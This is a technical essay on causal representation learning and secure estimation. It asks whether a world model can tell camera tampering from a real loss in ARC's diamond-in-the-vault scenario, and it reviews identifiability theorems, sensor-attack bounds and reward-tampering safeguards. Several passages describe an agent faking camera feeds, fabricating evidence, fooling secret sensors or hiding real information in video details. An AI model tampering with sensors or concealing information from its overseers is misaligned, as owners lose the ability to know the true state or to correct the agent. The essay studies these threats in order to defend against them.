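Even if the images contain enough information about both the diamond and the camera, a model can still store it so that no latent, or group of latents, represents the diamond alone. Researchers in causal representation learning look for conditions that rule this out, so that a learner can recover the hidden variables behind its data and, often, how those variables influence each other. A hidden variable is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to a stated ambiguity.

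We represent the hidden state of the world as a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_d). The observation map g turns this state into an observation, o = g(s), and the encoder maps o to the latents z. So z = h(s), where h is g followed by the encoder. The learner never observes s or g.

Nobody expects to get h(s) = s, because the data can't show in what order or in what units the world's variables come. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, distinguish several weaker results:

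- **Affine recovery:** the latents are an invertible linear mixture of the hidden variables.
- **Permutation recovery:** each latent is an invertible function of a single hidden variable, in an unknown order.
- **Block recovery:** a group of latents corresponds to a group of hidden variables, which may stay mixed within the group.

Block recovery would be enough to tell tampering from real change, because the model only has to keep x, the facts the task is about, apart from c, which includes the camera. It doesn't have to separate the diamond's height from its distance.

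### Two sets of hidden variables, one set of images

Let x be the diamond's position on a shelf and c the camera's tilt. Suppose that they are independent and that each has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

u = (x + c)/√2 and v = (c − x)/√2.

The variables u and v are also Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. They are jointly Gaussian and their covariance is (Var c − Var x)/2 = 0, so they are independent. Since x = (u − v)/√2 and c = (u + v)/√2, an observation map can recover x and c from u and v and then apply g, which produces exactly the same image.

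A world built from x and c therefore produces the same images, with the same probabilities, as a world built from u and v. A learner cannot work out which world it is in from images alone, however many it sees. If the learner's latents are u and v, either moving the diamond or tilting the camera changes both.

The pair (u, v) is (x, c) rotated by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work too. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe this as an old problem in statistics. It has a known solution if the observation map is linear and the variables are not Gaussian, because rotating such variables makes them dependent. This solution fails if the map is nonlinear. Komanduri and colleagues give a construction that stretches each variable until it is Gaussian, rotates the variables, and then undoes the stretching. The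 new variables are independent and have the original distributions.

An earlier result, by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), is an even bigger problem for a learner that looks only for independent variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) restates it as follows. For any two random variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, if the variables are the brightness of two pixels, one can replace the second with its rank among all images in which the first pixel is equally bright. This rank is as likely to be high as low whatever the first pixel's brightness, so the two are independent. The learner could then accept the first pixel's brightness as one of the world's hidden variables, although it only describes how the image looks.

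*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of the rotation argument. For two or more independent hidden variables with any probability density, infinitely many one-to-one maps produce new variables that have the same distribution but each depend on every old variable. Both sets explain the data equally well, so a method that separates the variables in one set must mix together those in the other.

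Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. They tried six methods, each with six settings and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the setting mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables.

The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions about the world that happen to be right, but not that learning is hopeless. It also concerns learners given only unordered observations, while a world model is trained on sequences that include the agent's actions.

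### What breaks the tie?

Correlations over time can break the tie. Suppose the camera's tilt drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, while the diamond moves often and its position has a correlation of only 0.1. The covariance between u at one step and v at the next is then (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, so u helps predict v. Because x and c never help predict each other, a learner that searches for independently evolving variables will select x and c. But if both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero and the tie would remain.

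In *Publications*, Hyvärinen describes the 1999 result as applying to data without temporal structure. He lists two later methods, from 2016 and 2017, that use temporal structure and provably recover the independent components.

Interventions can also let a learner tell hidden variables apart. An *intervention* is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. It may fix the value or only alter how the value depends on its usual causes. Komanduri and colleagues describe methods that learn from pairs of observations, one taken before and one after an intervention on a few hidden variables. Tampering is itself an intervention on c, so it could help a learner separate the camera from the diamond.

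Recording actions is not always enough, however. In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) study robots that learn from demonstrations, in which the demonstrator's actions respond to the state. A model can fit all the images and actions perfectly while its latents mix the variables that cause the actions with irrelevant ones, such as the look of a tablecloth. They prove that the model separates the two groups if, under some further conditions, it also uses as few latents as possible to produce each action. This is block recovery, but the demonstrator's behaviour determines the blocks. If a human guard responds to both the camera's tilt and the diamond, the two end up in the same block.

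Three papers from 2026 prove recovery for joint-embedding predictive architectures, the family that includes LeWorldModel.

### Gaussian variables, recovered up to a rotation

LeWorldModel builds on LeJEPA, a training method that pulls the latents of two related observations together while pushing the distribution of all latents towards a Gaussian. LeJEPA uses neither a predictor nor actions. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) study in which worlds LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables.

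They assume that the hidden variables are independent and evolve without influencing each other, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each next value is a function of the present value plus independent noise. For the main theorem the variables are also Gaussian and all change at the same rate:

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's present and next value. The observation map can be highly nonlinear. The learner minimises the average squared distance between h(s) and h(s′), and its latents must have the standard Gaussian distribution.

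Theorem 1 shows that the smallest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)d. The learner reaches it if and only if h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof compares how strongly different functions of a hidden variable are correlated from one step to the next. Because the variance of the latents is fixed, bringing consecutive latents closer together is the same as making them more strongly correlated. Any function of a Gaussian variable can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts using Hermite polynomials. If the hidden variable has a correlation of ρ between consecutive steps, the part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9, the quadratic part 0.81 and the cubic part about 0.73. Any nonlinear part in a latent therefore lowers its correlation and raises the loss, so the best latents are linear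 functions of the hidden variables. The Gaussian constraint then forces the linear map to be a rotation.

Theorem 2 proves a converse, that within this class of worlds the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the best latents are always linear. For other distributions, the most persistent function of a variable is still monotonic, but it is curved.

Klindt and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with up to 4,096 hidden variables. They measured recovery by R², the share of the variance in the true variables that a linear function of the latents explains. R² stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 it fell to 0.663 when they trained on batches of 256 examples, but batches of 1,024 raised it to 0.9994.

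The result was much worse on data from an agent with a goal. The Reacher is a simulated arm whose hidden variables are its two joint angles. When Klindt and colleagues drew the angles from the Gaussian process above and trained an encoder on the rendered images, R² reached 0.95. When they trained the same kind of encoder on frames from 10,000 episodes in which the arm pursued goals, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latents. With consecutive frames, a linear readout of the latents explained 71% of the variance in one joint's angle and none in the other's.

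Goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once, because the angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different rates and their range was limited. The test can't show which of these made recovery worse. The vault would break even more assumptions. The camera's condition has only two values, so it isn't Gaussian. If the false feed is permanent, the camera never returns to normal, so the distribution of its condition changes over time. If a thief covers the lens before taking the diamond, the camera's condition and the diamond's presence become dependent.

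Klindt and colleagues also tried encoders with fewer latents than there were hidden variables. These encoders kept part of the hidden state nearly intact and recovered the rest poorly, and which part they keep is an open question. A real building has far more hidden variables than an encoder has latents, and the theorem does not guarantee that the encoder will keep the camera's state.

### What the rotation does to the camera and the diamond

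Even in a world that meets every assumption, the theorem allows the latents to be u and v, the mixtures of diamond and camera from the example above. With many hidden variables, a typical rotation makes every latent depend partly on the camera. No information is lost, because some weighted sum of the latents still equals the diamond's position. But the data don't reveal the weights, so someone who wants to define a goal in terms of the diamond has to find them another way.

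Klindt and colleagues prove that the rotation is harmless for planning if rotating the state leaves the cost of a plan unchanged. The distance to a goal state, which LeWorldModel uses, is such a cost. The result helps little with tampering, because a cost that counts only the diamond and ignores the camera does change under rotation.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to remove the rotation. Rotating a Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged, so no test on the distribution of the latents can detect it. The method instead uses each latent's footprint, the set of observed variables it affects. Suppose the diamond affects 200 pixels and the camera's gain, which brightens or darkens the whole image, affects all 10,000, for a total of 10,200 links between latents and pixels. If the two latents are mixtures, each affects all 10,000 pixels, and the total is 20,000. A learner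 that searches for the rotation with the fewest links will therefore find the original pair.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every hidden variable, up to its sign and the order of the variables, as long as no two have the same footprint and the effects on a pixel don't systematically cancel. One footprint may lie entirely inside another, which they say matters for variables such as camera gain. In tests on encoders trained from rendered images, their method did as well as a rotation fitted with the true values. They have not tried it on a physical robot.

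This is encouraging for distinguishing tampering from real change, because many camera faults affect the whole image, while a diamond affects only part of it. However, the method cannot separate the diamond from a device that alters only the pixels where the diamond can appear, because both affect the same pixels. It can only separate the pair from everything else.

### Two margins for a world with actions

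Klindt and colleagues leave out actions, and an agent that can tamper obviously has them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add them in the simplest way:

sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ + B·aₜ + noise.

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how actions change it. States, actions and noise are Gaussian, the distribution of states stays the same over time, and the observation map is invertible. The learner trains an encoder and a predictor F together so that F predicts the next latents as closely as possible from the current latents and the action. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if two margins are positive, the best encoder recovers the state up to a rotation and F recovers the average effect of every action up to the same rotation.

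**The representation margin** depends on how predictable the hidden variables are. Each direction in the space of states has a predictable share, which is the fraction of the variance in the next state along that direction that the present state and action can predict. The margin is the smallest share minus the square of the largest. The largest share is squared because a nonlinear function of the most predictable variable can have a predictable share as high as the square of that variable's share. If this exceeds the share of some hidden variable, the learner might do better to encode the nonlinear function and leave out the hidden variable. In the world of Klindt and colleagues, all variables are equally predictable, so the margin is always positive.

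Suppose the vault camera's tilt hardly ever changes, giving it a predictable share of 0.99, while people often move the diamond, giving it a share of 0.5. The margin is then 0.5 − 0.99², or about −0.48, so the theorem no longer excludes an encoder that represents the camera in two different ways and the diamond not at all. With a camera this steady, every other hidden variable would need a share above 0.98 to satisfy the condition.

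A negative margin doesn't mean that recovery fails. In experiments with two hidden variables and four nonlinear observation maps, Zhang and colleagues found that the error changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero.

**The transition margin** measures how much the agent's action varies in a given state during data collection, in the direction of least variation. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, so that a = Ks for some matrix K, the data determine only the combined effect A + BK. We then can't tell how the state would have changed without the action or under a different one.

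If the margin is positive but small, the effects of actions are identifiable in principle but easy to get wrong. Theorem 3 shows that for any small error δ on the actions in the data, there is a predictor with that error whose error on more varied actions is δ divided by the margin. If the agent mostly follows a fixed rule and adds random noise of size σ to its actions, the margin is σ². The error on the varied actions can then be 100 times as large with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 times as large with σ = 0.01, and it has no limit at σ = 0. A trained network may well do better, since the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists.

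Zhang and colleagues trained models at six noise levels, from σ = 0 to σ = 1. Models trained without noise predicted the effects of the usual actions accurately but those of other actions badly. They then had each model choose among 210 action sequences to reach a goal. When the training data had little noise, the chosen sequences often ended far from where the model had predicted. As the noise increased, this error almost disappeared.

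So a model that has rarely or never seen a tampering action can have a record of excellent predictions and still be wrong about what tampering does. It might predict that putting a photograph over the lens leaves the diamond where it is, or that the photograph puts a diamond in the vault. The second kind of error is especially dangerous because a planner compares the predicted results of many actions and picks the best.

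The theorem's linearity assumption also makes learning unusually easy. If effects are linear, an agent that moves the camera by a millimetre learns what happens when it moves the camera by a metre. But the agent can learn the effects of taping a photograph to the lens only from similar cases, because taping is not a larger version of any small movement.

### One latent for each variable

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, drop the Gaussian and linear assumptions and still get the strongest of the three results. In their setting, each hidden variable's next value depends on some of the present variables, the action and its own independent noise. The map from hidden variables to observations is smooth and invertible. They train an encoder and a predictor to give the next latents a high probability while keeping the latents spread out. The predictor must treat the next latents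 as independent of each other given the present latents and the action.

Their main condition is that the actions differ enough in their effects. For each action, the logarithm of the probability density of each hidden variable's next value has a slope and a curvature at that value, which gives 2d numbers for the d hidden variables. When the numbers for one baseline action are subtracted from those for 2d other actions, the resulting 2d lists of differences must be linearly independent, which requires at least 2d + 1 actions. Under these conditions, each latent is an invertible function of exactly one hidden variable (Theorem 3.3).

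The proof has three steps:

1. At the optimum, the latents keep everything about the hidden state that the previous state and action help to predict. Because the actions are varied, this is possible only if h is locally invertible.
2. The log-probability of the next state is a sum with one term per hidden variable, and the predictor's log-probability is a sum with one term per latent. If one hidden variable depended on two latents, the two sums would generally disagree. Each of the 2d differences between actions gives an equation for the amount of mixing, and since the equations are independent, the amount must be zero.
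3. Each hidden variable therefore depends on a single latent. Because h is locally invertible, no latent is left over, and the pairing stays the same throughout the space of states.

The rotation from the earlier theorems is gone, so the diamond and the camera get separate latents. But the condition on actions is demanding, because the agent must act on both the diamond and the camera, in several ways, while gathering its data. If no action affects how the camera's condition changes, the camera's slope and curvature are the same for every action, so all the differences are zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The same is true for the diamond. Tampering by someone else doesn't help meet this condition if the model has no record of it as an action.

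With Gaussian noise, the curvature depends only on the size of the noise, so the actions must change how uncertain each variable's next value is, as well as its average. Guarding would make the diamond's next state less uncertain, because it removes the risk of theft. An action that always tilts the camera with the same precision would not change how uncertain the camera's next state is. The vault's four actions are also too few, since two hidden variables require five.

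If each latent follows one hidden variable, the theorem as stated also implicitly requires the hidden variables to be independent of each other. It puts a weight above 1 on keeping the latents spread out, and the optimum in the proof then spreads them perfectly evenly, which makes them independent. The requirement is not met if thieves cover the camera before stealing the diamond, because tampering and theft are then correlated. A weight of exactly 1 removes the requirement, and the rest of the proof still works.

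In simulations, Liu and colleagues matched each learned variable with one true variable and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. With five hidden variables, the score rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven, so recovery can be fairly good even when its condition isn't met. Scores dropped when the actions changed only the averages or only the noise.

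They also compared their method with two existing kinds of world model on four visual control tasks, and it separated the variables better on all of them. On one task, a nonlinear readout from the latents of an existing model called PLDM recovered the true state almost completely (R² = 0.989), but the model scored only 0.485 on separating the variables. Its latents contained nearly all the information about the state but mixed the variables together. A test that only measures whether the diamond's position can be decoded from the latents would not detect this mixing.

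Recovering the variables separately does not label them. Suppose one latent follows the diamond and another follows the camera. The theorem doesn't establish which is which, or whether a high value means that the diamond is present or absent. Someone could find out by moving the diamond and watching which latent changes, but this uses knowledge that the learner doesn't have. More data from the same source would not supply that knowledge, because what counts as x and what counts as c depends on what the owner wants.

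### When the image does not determine the state

Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the observation map is invertible, so that the image fully determines the hidden state, as do Liu and colleagues. Klindt and colleagues don't list this among their assumptions, but they need it too. Their optimum, h(s) = Qs, gives different latents to different states, which no encoder can do if two states produce the same image.

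A false feed that hides the diamond breaks this assumption, so the theorems don't apply to the case that matters most to the owner.

Treating the last hundred images and actions as a single observation helps restore the assumption for variables that several images reveal together, such as speed. It doesn't help with the diamond behind a false feed, because even the full history gives only a probability that the diamond is still there. A model can do no better than to get this probability right, but none of the three theorems covers this case. Zhang and colleagues list partially observed worlds as a subject for future work.

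Liu and colleagues tested what happens as the assumption fails. They removed more and more observed variables while keeping the number of hidden variables the same, and the recovery score fell from 0.958 to 0.531. The score is an average, so some hidden variables may still have been recovered well. But a false feed removes precisely the part of the observation that depends on the diamond.

Recovering a hidden variable may still be possible when a theorem's assumptions fail. If the feed can be removed, the model must still track the diamond to predict accurately, but the theorems don't guarantee that training will produce a separate latent for it.

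### Tampering that leaves a trace

Many kinds of tampering leave a trace in the image. Suppose the agent can push the diamond along its shelf and can also tilt the camera. Both actions move the diamond within the image, but tilting moves the shelf as well, so the image determines both the diamond's position and the tilt. If the agent has tried enough different pushes and tilts, the theorem of Liu and colleagues implies that the model learns one latent for the diamond and another for the camera, without labels or rewards. When the agent later tilts the camera to make the diamond appear in the right place, only the camera's latent changes.

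This answers the question for one class of cases, and the answer probably extends to blur, glare and dirt on the lens. It may also extend to clumsy fakes, such as a photograph in which the shadows never move, as long as some of the real scene still shows. A better fake leaves less of the real scene in the image, and recovery in the experiments got worse as observations lost information.

The condition on data may be the harder one to meet in practice. An agent that pursues a goal repeats the actions that work, and the Reacher test shows how poorly such data can work for recovering hidden variables. To satisfy the theorems, a designer would have to let the agent push diamonds and tilt cameras just to vary the data, in a laboratory or simulation where this does no harm. A model trained on these data would separate the camera from the diamond, but it would also accurately predict which actions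 would fool the camera.

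## Can extra sensors, experiments or periods of trusted data settle the matter?

The theorems about a single observation do not apply when a false feed hides the diamond, because the image no longer determines the state. A second camera might still show the diamond.

### What several cameras have in common

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, study learners that receive several observations of the same moment, called *views*. Each view depends on only some of the hidden variables. Suppose two cameras film a diamond on a shelf, where x is the diamond's position and c₁ and c₂ are the cameras' tilts:

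o₁ = g₁(x, c₁) and o₂ = g₂(x, c₂).

Both views share x, while each tilt affects only one of them. The learner trains one encoder per camera, with as many latents as there are shared variables. Here that is a single number between 0 and 1. The loss is

average distance between z₁ and z₂ − entropy of z₁ − entropy of z₂.

The distance term pulls the two cameras' latents together. The entropy terms favor latents that spread evenly over their range, which prevents collapse. Theorem 3.2 shows that at the minimum, each encoder computes an invertible function of only the shared variables (block recovery). If z₁ also changed with the first camera's tilt, the second encoder would have to match that change using an image that does not show it.

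The theorem assumes that each image determines the variables behind it, and that essentially every combination of hidden variables can occur. The variables can be correlated, so the guarantee for x still holds if a thief usually tilts a camera before stealing the diamond, as long as tilting sometimes happens without theft and theft sometimes happens without tilting. Recovering the tilt as a separate variable is harder, and the result for that case requires the tilt to be independent of x.

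Yao and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with six hidden variables and four views. Two of the variables were common to all four views. When the variables were independent, the learned latents explained almost all the variance in the shared variables and almost none in the others. Real and rendered images were harder. On two image data sets, the method scored 0.42 and 0.30 for separating the variables, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for an older method.

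Tilting one camera changes only that camera's view, so it leaves the shared latent unchanged. If a photograph is placed over the first camera's lens, its image no longer determines x and the theorem doesn't apply. Encoders trained on untampered images may still be useful in that case. The first camera's encoder would compute the diamond's position in the photograph and the second camera's encoder would compute its real position, so the owner could notice that they disagree.

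Now suppose someone puts up a screen that fills both cameras' views, and let w be the diamond's position in the picture on the screen. The images become g₁(w, c₁) and g₂(w, c₂), which is the original problem with w in place of x. A learner trained on these images recovers w, and its two encoders agree perfectly on the position of the pictured diamond. If some of the real shelf remains visible, the two views share both x and w, and the theorem allows the latents to mix them.

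The theorem separates variables by which views they affect, so a corruption that affects every view counts as shared, as does a lamp that brightens both images. A sensor that the screen doesn't affect can help. If the shelf measures pressure and the cameras still capture some of the real diamond, x is the only variable that all three views share.

### How many false sensors can an owner tolerate?

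Control engineers ask the same question about power grids and factories, where an adversary chooses which sensors to corrupt. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study the system

sₜ₊₁ = A·sₜ and oₜ = M·sₜ + eₜ.

The matrix A describes how the state changes, and M describes how the sensors respond to the state. Each entry of oₜ is one sensor's reading. The error eₜ is zero for uncorrupted sensors and can take any value for corrupted ones. The engineer knows A and M, and that at most q sensors are corrupted, but doesn't know which. The same sensors are corrupted throughout.

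Fawzi and colleagues prove that the engineer can recover the state if and only if any two different states would produce different untampered readings at more than 2q sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, give an equivalent condition, which is that the system must remain *observable* after any 2q sensors are removed. A system is observable if its untampered readings over time determine its state.

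The factor of two comes from an ambiguity. Suppose states a and b produce different readings at only 2q sensors, and half of those sensors show the readings for a while the other half show the readings for b. Either the state is a and the second half is false, or the state is b and the first half is false. Each explanation needs q false sensors, so the agent can't tell from the readings which is correct.

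For identical cameras that all film the same diamond, the results are easy to list:

| Cameras | False cameras the owner can always detect | False cameras the owner can always correct for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | up to 2 | 1 |
| 5 | up to 4 | up to 2 |

With two cameras, the owner can see that they disagree but not which is right. If there are three cameras and at most one is false, the two that agree are right. If two of the three are false and agree with each other, the owner still sees a disagreement, but a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

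*Linear system security* (2017) extends this count to sensors that differ from one another. Its security index is the smallest number of sensors that an undetectable attack can corrupt. If a system has seven sensors and an index of five, the engineer can always detect up to four corrupted sensors and correct for up to two.

No arrangement allows correction once half the sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all choices of A and M allow the largest possible number of false sensors to be corrected, but the exceptions include ordinary systems, such as a freely rolling cart with two position sensors and a speedometer. The cart's starting position can't be worked out from its speed, so the system isn't observable without the two position sensors. The engineer therefore can't correct for even one false sensor.

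Changing how the cart moves can fix this. If a local controller pulls the cart back towards a fixed point, like a spring, then changes in speed depend on position, and speedometer readings over time are enough to work out both position and speed. The same three sensors can then tolerate a false one. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of systems, a suitable controller can raise the number of tolerable false sensors to the maximum while still controlling the system well. However, the controller needs uncorrupted access to the state.

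*A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the 2q condition for a class of nonlinear systems, and a review, *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), still gives it as the standard result. Using it can take a lot of computation, since finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues replace this search with an easier optimisation that works under a stricter condition.

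A learned world model doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because it has to estimate A and M, perhaps from data that already include tampering. The limit on the number of false sensors is an even bigger assumption, because the theorem doesn't account for the effort needed to corrupt them. If five cameras send their images through one recorder, a single change to the recorder makes all five false. A planner that searches for actions with good predicted images from all five cameras favours such changes. Two cameras with separate cables and storage may therefore protect the diamond better than five that share a recorder.

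### Testing a sensor instead of watching it

Suppose the owner of the vault is at first 90% sure that the camera works and 10% sure that it has always been stuck on "present". While the agent guards the diamond, the camera shows the same image in either case, so the owner learns nothing by watching. If the agent waits instead of guarding the diamond, a working camera shows n images of "present" in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, and a stuck one with probability 1. After 21 such images, the two possibilities are about equally likely, but the diamond has been exposed to the thief for 21 steps.

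An experiment is much faster. If the owner briefly carries the diamond out of the vault, a single image shows whether the camera works.

Each test checks only the link it disturbs. If the owner switches off the light and the image goes dark, the camera is responding to light. This rules out an old recording but not a glass copy of the diamond, which would also go dark. Moving a second camera around the shelf can expose a flat photograph, because a real object looks different from the side. Restoring a camera, as the "clear" action does in the vault, shows where the diamond is now but not when it disappeared.

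The agent may have little reason to run any of these tests. If it has guarded the diamond from the start, it knows the diamond is there and gains nothing from a test. Suppose instead that it assigns probability 0.59 to the diamond still being there behind a false feed and 0.41 to the vault being empty, and that it keeps guarding, which reduces its reward by 0.05 per step. A test that settles the question would save an expected 0.41 × 0.05, or about 0.02, per remaining step, so with 100 steps left it would be worth up to about 2 to the agent.

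If the agent's reward depends on the image, it has the opposite motive, because a false feed already gives it the maximum reward and a test that restores the camera can only lower that reward. The owner has the most consistent motive to test, since they want to know about the diamond in every case, but they may need the agent's help to do it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers asking a second AI to design an experiment to expose tampering. The experiment fails if the tampering also affects the machinery that runs it or the sensors that record the result.

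One could run the experiment through the sensors and motors the agent itself relies on, since an agent that ruined these could not act. ARC answers that the agent might by then be using other tools it has built. It might also make its sensors' output look harmless to people while keeping it useful to itself, for instance by hiding the real information in fine details of a video.

An experiment can also create the evidence it is supposed to find. An AI asked to show that a camera's picture is false could tamper with a working camera and present the result. The owner might guard against this by counting steps, assuming that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. ARC supposes that tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps would then take 10 steps to expose, but tampering that lasted 3,100 steps would take 300, which is more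 than the simple attempt took. Counting steps would therefore make the most thoroughly altered vault look the safest.

### A few states the owner can vouch for

Trusted data are sensor readings from times when the owner knows the sensors were accurate, perhaps because someone was standing in the vault. Everitt and Hutter use such data to design an agent that can rule out tampering actions without being given a list of them.

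The agent doesn't know the right utility function and learns about it from the rewards a judge gives. It holds two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will *receive* reward r in state s, including any effect of tampering. C(u) is the probability it gives to each candidate utility function u. This implies a second prediction, C(r | s), which is the total probability of the candidates that assign r to s. It is the probability that an *honest* judge would give r. The agent may take an action only if

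B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

Everitt and Hutter call such an action consistency-preserving. Their example is a chess program with two candidate utility functions, both of which assign 0 to a neutral position. The first, which has probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second, which has probability 1/3, assigns +1. If the program is not restricted to consistency-preserving actions, its best plan is to lose and fix its reward sensor at 1. This reward fits only the second function, so the program becomes certain that losing is good and values the loss at 1.

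The restriction forbids this plan because the agent would be certain to receive a reward of 1, while an honest judge would give that reward with probability only 1/3. An honest loss has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The general argument is short. For a permitted action, B can be replaced by C, and averaging the agent's updated belief in u over the rewards it might receive gives back its original belief:

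Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u).

The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets, but it can't choose an action to push its beliefs towards an easier goal. Similarly, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't convince anyone that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. It follows that the value of a permitted action depends on the states it leads to and the agent's present beliefs about utility, and no longer on the rewards (Theorem 14). As with Theorem 22, this removes only the incentive to tamper. In the neutral position, for example, a sensor stuck at 0 still passes the test, because an honest judge would also give 0.

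To apply the test, the agent needs a C that matches B wherever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter calculate C from a few trusted states. In each of these states, the probability of receiving a given reward must equal the total probability of the utility functions that assign that reward to the state. With seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, each state gives seven equations for ten unknown probabilities, so one state is not enough.

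In their experiment, two well-chosen trusted states were enough. The small world had 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four conditions of the reward sensor: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent recovered the probabilities to high precision, and under most settings the only actions that passed its test led to honest states.

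This result mainly confirms the algebra, because Everitt and Hutter built the correct effect of every sensor condition into the agent's predictions. The ten utility functions also happened to differ on the two trusted states. But in the vault, "the diamond is inside" and "the image shows the diamond" agree in every state where the camera is accurate, so no number of such states can distinguish them.

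The restriction still works if the agent divides its belief equally between the two. In the state where the diamond is gone and the false feed brings a reward of 1, the agent is certain to receive 1, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of only 1/2. If the agent instead puts all its belief in the image, the probabilities match and the restriction allows tampering.

Tampering also passes the test if the world model has the flaw that Theorem 22 can't exclude, a "diamond" latent that tracks the image. The model then predicts a reward of 1 after tampering and predicts that an honest judge would also give 1. Both predictions depend on the same represented state, so comparing them can't reveal that the state is false. Everitt and Hutter also leave open how well the method works when B and C match only approximately, as learned probabilities would, and when the agent takes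 more than one action.

### Calibrating one reading against others

Even if the learner has recovered the right variable, trusted measurements can help determine its scale. Recovery up to an invertible function leaves the scale unknown, and the scale can affect which policy has the higher average. Suppose a vault holds gold, and the learned latent is the square of the gold's weight in kilograms. One policy always leaves 5 kg in the vault. Another leaves 1 kg or 8 kg with equal probability, an average of 4.5 kg. The first policy keeps more gold on average, but the second has the higher average latent, 32.5 compared with 25.

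In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025), Yao, Huang and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in estimating an action's average effect on a latent outcome. They conclude that someone must measure the outcome directly or supply other information. Weighing the gold on a few occasions would be enough.

Sometimes nobody can measure the outcome directly. Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, consider records of disaster losses, which can be too high or too low because counties collect data differently. Their method uses *proxies*, other measurements that depend on the real damage but not on how anyone reports it, such as readings from physical sensors. They describe the reported loss as

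reported loss = true loss + α · b,

where b is 1 for a biased report and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bias. The method has three steps:

1. A neural network learns latents for the real damage from the proxies and facts about the county. It never receives the reported losses, so it can't absorb the reporting bias.
2. With these latents fixed, a second network learns a latent for the bias from whatever the reported losses add.
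3. The method matches each report that looks biased with unbiased-looking reports of similar damage, and averages the differences to estimate α.

If reports in the group treated as biased average 12 million dollars and their matches average 10 million, the estimate of α is 2 million. But we can't tell from the data alone which group is biased, because one may exaggerate or the other may leave things out. In their artificial tests, Vishnubhatla and colleagues settle this by assuming that α is not negative. Similarly, when two cameras disagree, someone must specify which one a world model should rely on.

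Their identification proof also assumes that the damage and bias latents have already been recovered, then shows that comparing reports with the same damage gives the effect of removing the bias. It is harder to establish that the networks recover those latents. The method also requires proxies that the bias cannot affect. This assumption is reasonable for disasters, because a county office cannot alter a seismograph's record. It may fail for an agent that can physically reach the proxy sensor and would gain from changing it.

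### Counterexamples to adding sensors

An owner could keep some sensors secret. The model would learn to predict one set of cameras, and only the people who judge its answers would see a second set. ARC objects that the model may learn to predict both sets, since predicting ten cameras may be little harder than predicting one. It could notice the secret cameras or infer them from the owner's past behaviour, and then answer as a person who had seen all the readings would.

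The owner can train the model only on recordings made before the new cameras were installed, so that it has no record of where they are. But a model that has learned much about people has also learned that they use microphones and hidden cameras, and it can allow for them in general. Secret sensors also become less reliable with use. If they reveal tampering and the owner adjusts the design until they stop detecting it, the new design may simply be one that fools the secret sensors too.

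Another proposal is to ask the model what a sensor would have shown if someone had installed it. The owner trains the model on descriptions of many real sensors and their readings, then gives it descriptions of sensors that don't exist. Every description in training matched a real sensor, so training doesn't determine how the model treats descriptions of sensors that don't exist. The correct prediction might even be a false reading, because an agent that finds and alters every sensor in the vault would have altered the extra one too.

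The owner could train the model on examples with a sensor's data withheld, for instance by recording sound with a microphone and training the model to predict it from the video alone. But the model may learn to predict the output of whatever procedure produced the examples, which may differ from what an untouched microphone would have picked up.

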